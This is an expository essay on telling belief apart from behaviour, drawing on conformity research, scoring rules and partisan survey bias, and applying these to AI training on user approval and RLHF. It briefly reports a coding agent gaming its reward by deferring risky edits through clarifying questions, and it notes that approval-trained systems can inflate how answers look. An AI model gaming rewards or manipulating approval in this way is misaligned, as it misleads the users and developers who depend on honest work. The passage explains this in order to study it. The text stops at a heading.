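# Measuring what people believe and measuring what they do as training signals for AI

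## Why an action does not reveal a belief

Companies train AI systems partly on what people do with them. Users rate answers, accept suggestions, copy text and come back the next day, and developers use these actions to decide which outputs a system should produce more often. But an action may not reflect what the person believes. Researchers in psychology, economics and the study of persuasion have long tried to tell whether someone changed their mind or only went along.

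A shop owner asks an AI assistant which accounting program to buy. The assistant recommends one, and she clicks "accept". Its reasons may have convinced her that the program will suit her shop. Or she may think it will probably disappoint her, but accept because the trial is free and she can cancel. She may be short of time, or her business partner may like to see her follow the assistant's advice. The company's log records the same entry in every case.

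A *belief* is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true. It can be expressed as a probability, such as the owner giving a 0.7 chance that the program will handle her tax returns. An *attitude* is how far she favours or opposes something, which researchers usually measure by asking her to place herself on a scale. The two can vary independently, since she may think the program almost certain to work and still dislike it because of the firm that sells it. *Behaviour* is an observable act such as a click, a signature, a purchase or a donation. *Compliance* means doing or saying what somebody asks without privately accepting the reason for it. *Private acceptance* is a change in belief that remains when nobody is watching or rewarding it.

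### Compliance, identification and internalization

Pressure can raise compliance and lower private acceptance at the same time. In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (1953), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then had them write essays. He strongly encouraged one group to support the message and promised them an attractive reward for doing so, and he left another group much freer in what they wrote. The pressured pupils conformed more in their essays. But on separate questionnaires given before and after, the freer group's attitudes changed more, even among pupils whose essays had not conformed.

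Kelman came to think that two categories were too few, because religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" seemed to change their underlying beliefs, yet those beliefs depended heavily on outside support. In *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), he divided social influence into three processes, and he restated their definitions in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). People comply when they accept influence to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. They identify when they accept it to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. They internalize when the new behaviour or opinion fits their own values. Kelman's "compliance" is narrower than the everyday word. For example, a user who leaves a preselected box ticked out of inertia is not seeking approval, and this behaviour fits none of the three processes.

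The new opinion should show under different conditions for each process. Kelman tested this with Black college freshmen, who each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as controlling rewards and penalties, one as attractive, one as credible, and one as low in all three respects. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would see their answers to the first. The speaker would not see the second but was on their minds as they answered it. For the third, the speaker would not see their answers and was not on their minds. Students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed the new opinion only when the speaker would see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker expressed it when they had the speaker in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker expressed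 it on all three questionnaires.

The test worked because Kelman asked the same people under several conditions. A product log usually records a person under only one condition, while they are using the system, and any of the three kinds of opinion could produce the same click.

### The identification problem

Economists face a similar difficulty even when nobody applies any pressure. Suppose a device is worth 100 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it does not, and the buyer thinks it has a 0.4 chance of working. A buyer who cares only about the average result values it at 0.4 × 100 = 40 and will not pay 50 for it. Three changes would each lead to a sale.

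| Situation | Belief that it works | Value if it works | Price | Belief × value | Buys? | Most the buyer would pay for a ticket worth 10 if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 40 | No | 4 |
| Belief rises | 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 60 | Yes | 6 |
| Value rises | 0.4 | 130 | 50 | 52 | Yes | 4 |
| Price falls | 0.4 | 100 | 39 | 40 | Yes | 4 |

A seller who sees only a purchase cannot tell whether the buyer was confident, valued the item highly, or got a low price. Varying the price does not separate confidence from value. If the buyer accepts every price up to 40 and refuses anything higher, the seller learns only that belief times value equals 40. The belief could be 0.4 with a value of 100, 0.5 with a value of 80, or 0.8 with a value of 50.

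The ticket in the last column of the table reveals the buyer's belief separately from the value of the device. It pays 10 if the device works and nothing otherwise, whether or not its holder owns the device or has any use for it. The ticket is worth 10 times the buyer's probability that the device works, so its price changes when that belief changes and stays at 4 when only the value or the price of the device changes. A ticket price of 4 implies a probability of 0.4, and dividing 40 by 0.4 gives the device's value of 100.

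The price someone will pay for the ticket reveals her belief only if money is worth the same to her whether the device works or fails. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes an expert who expects a certain candidate to win an election but thinks the victory would be so disastrous that no winnings could matter to her afterwards. She will not bet on the candidate, so anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will get it wrong. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She values extra money more if he recovers. If it is worth twice as much to her in that case, and she gives recovery a chance of 0.4, she will pay up to about 5.7 for a ticket that pays 10 if he recovers, and an observer would infer that she gives recovery a chance of 0.57.

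Tsakas's remedy is to have the wife bet on something other than her husband's recovery. Suppose he is in a drug trial that assigns patients to drug or placebo with equal chances, and she does not know which he received. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which it was, so bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, or only if he does not, are free of the distortion. Suppose her bets imply that she puts the chance he had the drug at 0.6 if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not. Weighted by her chances of each outcome, these figures must average to the known 0.5, so she must put his overall chance of recovery at 0.5. By Bayes' rule, she then believes he has a 0.4 chance of recovering on placebo, that is, without the drug. The method still requires an assumption about what she cares about, but this assumption is far easier to defend.

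Most records of human choices include no such bets. The economist Charles Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that choices alone cannot in general separate what people want from what they expect, and that economists had dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations were correct. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of a sum of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Experimenters often see even splits and had taken them as a sign that people value fairness. Manski considered six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (purely selfish, or giving both players' payoffs equal weight) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish but expect low offers to be rejected.

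Mistaken assumptions about what people expect can reverse a researcher's conclusion. Manski had shown earlier that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they do not care about earnings at all. He recommended asking people directly for their probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices. People may distort their answers or give them little thought, so researchers sometimes pay them for accuracy, using formulas called scoring rules.

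Computer scientists met the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a person's goals from their behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that behaviour alone never determines these goals, because a person who cared about nothing would find all actions equally good, so indifference is consistent with anything the person does. Stronger assumptions help, such as that the person is fully rational and that the observer can choose the tasks the person faces. But people are often wrong or weak-willed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit, and its method infers preferences, false beliefs and temptations together. A handful of actions is often consistent with several combinations of the three. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek,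 Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. It proves that an observer can recover their preferences with guarantees in some settings, and that no such guarantee exists in others.

### How approval becomes a training target

A *training target* is the quantity that training pushes an AI system to increase. For example, the Tab feature in the code editor Cursor proposes the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives an illustrative reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the system does best by showing a suggestion whenever it estimates that p is above 0.25. Because acceptance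 is a keypress, the programmer's opinion of the code affects the reward only insofar as it affects whether they press the key.

For chatbots the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Developers take a language model that can continue a text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it responds to requests.
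2. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. From these comparisons the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number that predicts how well people would like it.
3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually holds it close to its starting point.

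*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the third step goes through so many answers that having people judge them all as they appear would be too expensive, so a reward model scores them instead. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and programming, for instance, developers also reward answers that a program can check.

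The score that drives training reflects an answer's quality only through human *approval*, a person's positive verdict on an output. The evaluator forms a belief about the answer, the belief contributes to the verdict, and the reward model predicts the verdict. Any of these steps can fail, and a better reward model fixes only the last, because it predicts approval more accurately without making approval a better measure of quality.

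Reward models trained on passive signals can easily leave out what users believe. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on clicks, copies and skips. They write an observed copy as Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user likes the answer and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that. People copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a line of friendly conversation, even if they enjoyed it. Wang and colleagues estimate T separately to avoid treating every uncopied answer as a bad one. Their equation has no term for what the user believes, so it counts a user who copies a wrong answer, believing it is right, as simply liking the answer.

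*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats an evaluator's feedback as a product of belief and value, as in the buyer example. For each feature of the AI's behaviour, it multiplies how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present by how much the evaluator values it, then adds up the results. The behaviour's true worth is calculated the same way, but with the actual strength of each feature instead of the believed strength. If developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could credit the approval to the behaviour the evaluator had in mind. But they would need a good model of those beliefs, and Lang and Forré's results are theoretical. Even with an exact model, some ambiguity about the evaluator's values can remain unless the recorded beliefs cover enough different combinations of features.

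All these signals are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for something that developers cannot measure directly. A proxy can be accurate until somebody optimises it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this usually happens in training. At first, answers that score well are better. As training continues, the model moves toward kinds of answer that the evaluators rarely saw, where the score depends on surface features that used to accompany quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training on those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

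*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that selecting on any imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. A system may also exploit the measure. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor's coding agent began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward formula did not penalise it for code it never wrote. They add that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that a reward which truly captured what users want could only improve the system. That is true, but it is doubtful whether the reward does capture what users want.

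The damage done by optimising a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the proxy's error. When they are more common in the goal, a very high score usually means a very good result, and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits over-optimisation but does not remove its cause.

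Training an AI system to win people's approval rewards every way of getting a "yes". The system can give better answers, so that people believe in them more and with good reason. It can also make the same answers look better, or make refusing more tiresome than agreeing.

### Tracking belief, truth and fair means

*Belief-sensitive feedback* changes when the person's belief changes, even if the visible action stays the same. In the table, the ticket is belief-sensitive but the purchase is not, because the purchase looks the same whether the belief is 0.4 or 0.6.

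A sincere belief may still be wrong. A buyer may believe that the device has a 0.6 chance of working when only three in ten such devices work. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on video and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to grasp a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Nobody had pressured or bribed the evaluators, and their approval matched their belief, but training on it rewarded the wrong behaviour.

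It also matters whether the person came to the belief by fair means. Someone who invents a customer survey to sell a device that works leaves the buyer with a true belief and a bad reason for it. Kelman's scheme only partly addresses this. It separates influence through rewards and penalties from influence through credibility, which he defined as expertise and trustworthiness, but an impostor can seem expert and trustworthy too. His categories describe how an opinion took hold and when the person will express it, but not whether the evidence behind it was honest. If a company rewarded an AI system whenever users' stated probabilities rose, it would reward invented evidence the same as sound evidence, unless someone also checked the claims and the methods of persuasion.

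## Answers given in public, in private and for money

A person who agrees with a group out loud may disagree with it in a private written answer. Since the 1950s, psychologists have separated compliance from private acceptance by asking the same question and varying who will learn the answer. Political scientists and economists have more often paid people for correct answers. Both methods can bring answers closer to what people believe, but researchers still dispute how close.

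### A majority that is plainly wrong

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) placed one male college student at a time in a group with seven to nine others who were working with the experimenter. The student thought he was taking an eyesight test. The experimenter showed a line beside three comparison lines, and each person in turn called out the number of the one that matched. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches longer or shorter than the right one. The student answered next to last, after hearing all but one of the others.

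When 37 other students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, they erred less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced the majority erred on 36.8% of the rounds where it was wrong, but they varied widely. About a quarter never gave a wrong answer, and slightly more than a quarter gave one on eight or more of the 12 rounds.

Asch ran a variation with 14 students to find out how much depended on speaking aloud. Each student arrived "late", and the experimenter gave him an excuse for leaving him out of the spoken round and invited him to write his answers down. He still heard the majority's answers before giving his own. The error rate fell to 12.5%, and the errors were milder. On some rounds the majority chose the line furthest from the right length. When students who spoke aloud erred on those rounds, they usually chose the same line as the majority, while those who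 wrote their answers always chose the line in between.

Writing answers instead of speaking them lowered the error rate by 24 points, leaving it 12 points above that of the students who worked alone. This suggests that about two thirds of the majority's effect came from having to speak, though 14 people are too few for a precise split. The written answers were also less private than they seem, because all but one of the writers assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. They said this made no difference to them, but Asch gave their assurance little weight because his participants regularly underestimated how much their circumstances affected them.

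### Two reasons to agree

A student who writes down the majority's wrong answer may be avoiding embarrassment, or he may have begun to doubt what he sees. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard called the first *normative influence*, which is conforming to what others expect, and the second *informational influence*, which is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence alone would produce compliance, and informational influence would produce private acceptance. If answers are anonymous, normative influence should shrink and informational influence should remain.

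Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task, with three people in the majority, and compared a face-to-face group with an anonymous one. In the anonymous group, partitions separated the students, who answered by pressing buttons. Lights on a panel appeared to show the others' choices, but the experimenters controlled them. Each student did one series with the lines in view and another in which the experimenter removed the lines before anyone answered. Some students also wrote down their own judgement before they saw the others', and some groups competed for theatre tickets promised to the five groups with the fewest errors.

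| Condition | Average errors, lines in view (out of 12) | Average errors, from memory (out of 12) | Total (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, prize for the best groups | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an erasable pad | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on paper | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |

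Anonymity lowered the total number of errors by only about 16%, and by much less when the lines stayed in view. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people took the others' answers as information even when there was little pressure to conform. But questionnaires after the experiment showed that many students in the anonymous condition had not realised their answers were anonymous, so some of the remaining errors may have been compliance.

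The prize for accuracy more than doubled the errors. It went to the whole group, and seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members, which nobody did in the ordinary anonymous condition. A reward for being right can raise conformity if it also gives people a reason to agree with one another.

Writing an answer down first had the opposite effect, cutting errors by about a third even on the erasable pad, which no one else would see. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that the pad kept students from misremembering their first judgement once they had seen the others'. Writing on paper reduced errors further, perhaps because students thought someone might read it. Asking for a first judgement gives researchers a baseline for measuring influence, but it also makes people harder to influence.

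### What later studies found about privacy

Later studies are less clear about whether privacy reduces conformity. In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 line-task experiments from 17 countries. Participants erred on 29% of the critical rounds on average, and on 25% in the strict replications. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Bond and Smith expected less conformity where the majority would not learn the participant's answer, but found no significant difference after controlling for group size and other features of the experiments.

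In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) reanalysed 125 such experiments and again found no general support for the assumption that people conform more in public. Only 15 collected private answers, and only four of those put the participant face to face with the majority. The comparison was also between different laboratories, which varied in many other ways. With so few private studies, the null result is weak evidence that privacy has no effect, but it does count against treating the drop in Asch's small written variation as a stable measure of how much agreement is insincere.

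Private answers can also understate how far the group has changed a person's mind. Bond suggests that people under strong pressure may react against the majority when they answer privately, to assert their independence. A participant who writes while everyone else speaks may also feel like an outsider and disagree for that reason.

Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, dealt with several of these problems by testing the same people in both conditions, as Kelman had done with his three questionnaires. The study was small, with 21 participants, all women. They judged the shade of a grey square on a scale from 1 to 99 alongside three confederates, people secretly working with the experimenters, and believed that the study compared typed with spoken responses. Everyone typed on some rounds and spoke on others,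 so typing singled nobody out. A participant might hear three spoken answers and then speak her own on one round, and type it on the next. The numerical scale also picked up small shifts that a choice among three lines would miss. Sowden and colleagues found both compliance and acceptance within the same individuals, and more compliance when the majority was larger.

### Paying for the right line

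Participants in these experiments lose nothing by naming the wrong line. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) tested whether paying for correct answers makes a difference. They recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and had each judge lines next to five confederates, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. Half the participants could earn one Swiss franc for every correct answer. In the rounds when the confederates were wrong, participants' error rate was 33% without payment and 25% with it.

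The payment reduced conformity but did not eliminate it. The 25% error rate does not measure sincere belief, because participants still answered aloud and had to weigh the franc against the discomfort of contradicting five people. A larger sum might have reduced the errors further.

Differences in task difficulty may partly explain why earlier studies of payment disagree. In a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues that Franzen and Mader describe, a $20 prize for the most accurate participants roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and raised it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson found in 2020 that payment made people more likely to choose the most popular answer to trivia questions. Payment strengthens the wish to be right, so these results make sense if people treat others' answers as evidence. They would then use whatever information they think is best, such as their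 own eyes when they can see the line clearly or the crowd's answer when they do not know the capital of a distant country.

The students in Bern also answered five questions about Swiss politics. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. Across the five questions, the difference averaged 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader could not pay for accuracy here, because a political opinion has no correct answer.

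### Partisans and facts

Political surveys also ask about facts, and supporters of different parties often give different answers. In a 2010 poll, 57% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats said that Barack Obama was a Muslim. Gaps on everyday matters are usually smaller. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, review studies with average gaps of between 12 and 15 percentage points on questions about the economy, crime and war.

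Some of these answers are surely insincere. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed Americans photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations and asked which picture contained more people. Among Donald Trump's voters, 15% chose the emptier one, which came from his inauguration, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. As with Asch's lines, everyone could see the right answer, but here the pressure to give a wrong one came from party loyalty rather than from a majority in the room.

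Political scientists call it *cheerleading* when a person believes one answer but gives another to support her side. To estimate how common this is, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, asked people about matters such as the price of petrol and the unemployment rate, and offered some of them $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They sorted the wrong answers by which party they favoured. For example, a Republican who underestimated unemployment in a year of Republican government made a "congenial" error, and a Democrat who did the same made an "uncongenial" one. Congenial errors were 12 percentage points more common than uncongenial ones without payment, and 6 points more common with it.

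In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran similar experiments and added a payment for answering "don't know". Paying only for correct answers closed about 60% of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Paying for "don't know" as well closed about 80%.

Paying for "don't know" matters because many people have no firm belief to report. Suppose a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 33 cents. A respondent who cares only about the money should answer if she thinks her best guess has more than a 33% chance of being right, and otherwise say "don't know". If "don't know" earns nothing, she should always guess, and she may have only the name of a party to base her guess on. Bullock and colleagues concluded that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they do not know.

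### Does payment reveal belief?

If the paid answers are sincere, half or more of the partisan gap was cheerleading. But payment also encourages people to think harder and recall facts they would otherwise have passed over, so it may have changed their answers rather than revealed ones they were hiding. Bullock and Lenz distinguish cheerleading from congenial inference, in which people who are unsure search their memories in a way that favours their party, or settle doubtful cases in its favour. Payment could reduce both, so we cannot tell from a smaller gap which of the two was responsible.

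A paid respondent may also give the answer she expects the researcher to count as correct. For example, if a survey offers a dollar for the right unemployment rate, someone who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures does best by giving the official one. Her answer moves towards the other party's, although her belief has not changed.

The partisan gap that remains when respondents are paid for correct answers is just as hard to interpret. It could come from sincere belief, or from loyalty that respondents value more than a dollar. Bullock and Lenz add that it could even come from trying to be accurate. A Republican who remembers nothing about inflation under Ronald Reagan may reason that Republican presidents manage the economy well and guess that inflation fell, while a Democrat may reason the opposite and guess that it rose. Bullock and Lenz judge that partisan gaps in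 surveys often do not reflect considered differences of belief, but that nobody can yet say precisely what they do reflect.

Other researchers think most of the disagreement is sincere. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports on experiments by Peterson and Iyengar, who paid for correct answers and let respondents look up information first. Payment narrowed the factual gap only modestly. It did not change which sources people chose, and their choices resembled their ordinary browsing. People who read mainly their own side's news can come to sincerely believe its errors, and paying them to answer honestly would not correct those beliefs.

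Asking about uncontested facts, with answers checked against a source that both sides accept, would reduce the incentive to guess which answer the researcher will mark correct. Paying for each correct answer would still show only which answer a person thinks most likely. Someone who gives an answer a 0.51 chance would choose it and earn the same amount as someone who gives it a 0.99 chance. To learn how confident people are, the researcher has to ask them for a probability and pay them according to its accuracy.

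### The quadratic scoring rule

Paying people for the probabilities they report can easily reward exaggeration. Suppose a person reports a probability q that a claim is true, and receives q dollars if it is true and 1 − q dollars if it is false. If she believes the claim has a 0.7 chance of being true, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars from an honest report, but 0.70 dollars from reporting 1.

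A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which the honest report has the highest expected payment. The quadratic rule is the standard example. It pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the claim is true and 1 − q² if it is false, so that the penalty is the square of the distance between the report and what happened. If the person's real belief is p, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²].

Multiplying this out gives 1 − p + 2pq − q², which can be rearranged as

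1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The first part, 1 − p(1 − p), depends only on her belief, so her report cannot change it. The last part subtracts the squared difference between her report and her belief, which is zero when q equals p and lowers her expected payment for any other report. With a belief of 0.7, the results are as follows.

| Report | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment with a belief of 0.7 |
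|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Other formulas have the same property. One is the logarithmic score, in which the payment depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. This score can also serve as a reward in training an AI system.

The derivation assumes that the person wants the highest average payment. Many people will accept a slightly lower average payment for a more certain one. In the table, a report of 0.5 pays 0.75 whatever happens, only 0.04 less than the honest report earns on average. Cautious people therefore have a reason to move their reports towards 0.5.

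Economists have a theoretical remedy, the *binarized* scoring rule, in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. A score of 0.79, for example, gives a 79% chance of winning $10. Since the only outcomes are winning and not winning, even a cautious person should want the highest chance of winning and therefore report honestly.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people behave as this theory predicts. They told participants the exact probability of an event, so participants knew what an honest report would be. Participants who saw detailed information about the payments gave more false reports than those who did not, and the false reports leaned towards the middle. The researchers also dropped the question about beliefs and let people choose directly among the pairs of winning chances that the rule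 offers. Most did not choose the pair that gave them the best overall chance of the prize.

The numbers in the table may explain why someone would move an answer toward the middle. A person who believes 0.7 but reports 0.6 loses 0.07 if the claim is true and gains 0.13 if it is false. The gain is larger than the loss, and the person has to weight both by their probabilities to see that the change loses 0.01 on average. Few people do this calculation, and skipping it lowers their score very little.

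This is a serious problem for studies that compare beliefs between groups. If one group puts a probability at 0.9 and another at 0.6, a pull towards the middle makes their beliefs look more alike than they are. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson argue that a scoring rule should pass tests of how people respond to it as well as satisfy the mathematics. Participants in their experiment were more truthful when they knew less about the formula, which suggests that simple instructions may work better than showing participants the payments in full.

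### When nobody can check the answer

A scoring rule compares answers with an outcome, but researchers can't observe the outcome for many questions, such as whether a person enjoyed a film or has ever cheated in an exam. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed a way to reward honesty on such questions. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how many other people will give each answer. She earns a bonus if her answer is more common than respondents predicted.

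The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share of people who gave an answer to the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Suppose 30% of respondents say "yes" when the mean prediction was 20%. Each of them scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If 70% say "no" when the mean prediction was 80%, each of them scores about −0.13. A separate part rewards accurate predictions, so that people take the forecast seriously.

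This rule rewards honesty because people can treat their own opinion as slight evidence of what everyone else thinks. A person who has cheated in an exam knows of at least one cheat, so she tends to give a higher estimate of cheating than others do. She should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, which makes "yes" her best answer. The same reasoning leads a person who has never cheated to say "no". Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The proof requires many respondents who start from the same assumptions about the population and update them rationally.

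Respondents seldom work any of this out. Researchers tell them that honest answers earn more and ask them to trust the formula. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, used the method to survey more than 2,000 psychologists about their own misconduct, with the rewards going to charity. Admissions rose, especially for the practices that respondents thought hardest to defend. We would expect this if shame had kept respondents from admitting misconduct, but the instructions alone could also have made them more candid.

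The method rewards sincerity but cannot reward truth. Someone who is honestly mistaken earns as much as someone who is right if their answers are equally common compared with the predictions. If the other respondents coordinate on a lie, lying may become the best reply.

### Answering as the researcher hopes

Participants in experiments often have an idea of what the researcher wants to find, and some try to help. The resulting distortion is called a *demand effect*. It can affect private answers too, since the researcher will read them, as Asch's writers assumed. It is a particular worry in studies of persuasion, because a person who has just read a one-sided argument, or talked with an AI system that defended one side, can easily guess how her attitude is supposed to have changed.

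De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, put bounds on the distortion by deliberately creating demand in both directions. They told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, such as give more money away, and told others that they expected them to do less. Suppose the first group gives $4.20 on average and the second $3.90. If the hints influence participants at least as much as their own guesses about what the experimenter wants, the average amount they would give with no demand lies between those two figures.

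Across 11 standard tasks from experimental economics, the mild hints moved behaviour by 0.13 standard deviations on average. On a scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 2.6 points. A much blunter request, which told participants they would do the researchers a favour by choosing more or less, moved behaviour by about 0.6 standard deviations. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth considered the mild hints closer to what happens in an ordinary experiment and concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest.

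Whether 0.13 is small depends on the effect that a researcher wants to detect. A large change in giving would still be detectable after a correction of that size, but many persuasion effects are about as small as the correction. The tasks also mostly involved decisions about money or effort, so participants had to give up one or the other to please the researcher. Moving a mark on an attitude scale requires neither, so the figure may not apply to self-reported attitudes. Researchers can check by running the same two-sided test on their own questions.

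### When the action changes the attitude

Acting against an attitude may change it, but all these methods assume that the belief or attitude exists before the answer and that a good measurement can uncover it. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked all of them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to 5.

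Students who had told no lie gave an average rating of −0.45, and those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05. Those who had lied for $1 gave 1.35, so the smaller payment had produced the larger change of attitude. Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they think. Students paid $20 could tell themselves that they had lied for the money, while those paid $1 lacked that excuse and could reduce the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad. Kelman's pressured pupils had shown a similar pattern.

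The psychologist Daryl Bem offered a simpler account in the 1960s. He proposed that people often work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour, much as an outsider would, so someone who praises a task for a single dollar may conclude that they enjoyed it. On either account, sincere private answers given after an action may differ from those the same person would have given before it. A shop owner who accepts an AI system's recommendation with some doubt may come to think better of it because she accepted it, and a survey the next day would record that as agreement.

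Evidence for the effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested it with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They used a later version of the experiment, in which people write an essay against their own view. They reminded some participants that they were free to refuse and gave others little choice. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change in the first group, because they cannot blame anyone else for writing the essay. The two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly.

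Both groups ended up closer to the position in their essays than a third group, who had written about something neutral. Writing against one's own view therefore seems to shift attitudes, but the freedom to refuse, which is essential according to the theory, had no detectable additional effect among nearly 5,000 participants. The writers may have persuaded themselves with the arguments they had to invent, or they may have wanted their answers to match what they had just written. Having someone unconnected with the essay ask the questions again some weeks later would help to distinguish these explanations, because a change made only for consistency in the moment should fade.

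## Listerine and the beliefs that advertising leaves behind

An advertisement can leave people with a false belief that lasts for years after the campaign ends. In the 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, used surveys to establish what the public believed about Listerine mouthwash and how long the belief would last. It then made the manufacturer advertise a correction, and researchers measured how much the belief declined.

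### A mouthwash for colds

Warner-Lambert had advertised Listerine to the public as a cold remedy since 1921. In *Does Corrective Advertising Affect the True Claims*, Gurol and Sotnick reproduce a television commercial in which a mother tells a neighbour that her children gargle with Listerine twice a day. She thinks they catch fewer colds and get over them sooner.

The FTC issued a complaint in 1972 and, after a hearing with 46 witnesses, concluded that Listerine neither prevented colds nor eased them (FTC, 1975). Listerine kills bacteria, but viruses cause colds, and they multiply in passages behind the nose that a gargle does not reach. Listerine did no more for a sore throat than salt water.

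Warner-Lambert replied that a large share of the public thought Listerine worked, and that people would not keep buying it if they had found from experience that it didn't. The FTC did not accept this as evidence. Colds end on their own, so someone who gargles may wrongly credit the mouthwash for the recovery, and people often feel better after taking something because they expect to. The company's trial with schoolchildren had a similar flaw. The comparison group used no mouthwash for two years, then gargled for two more with coloured water that did not taste or smell like Listerine.

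### Proving what the public believed

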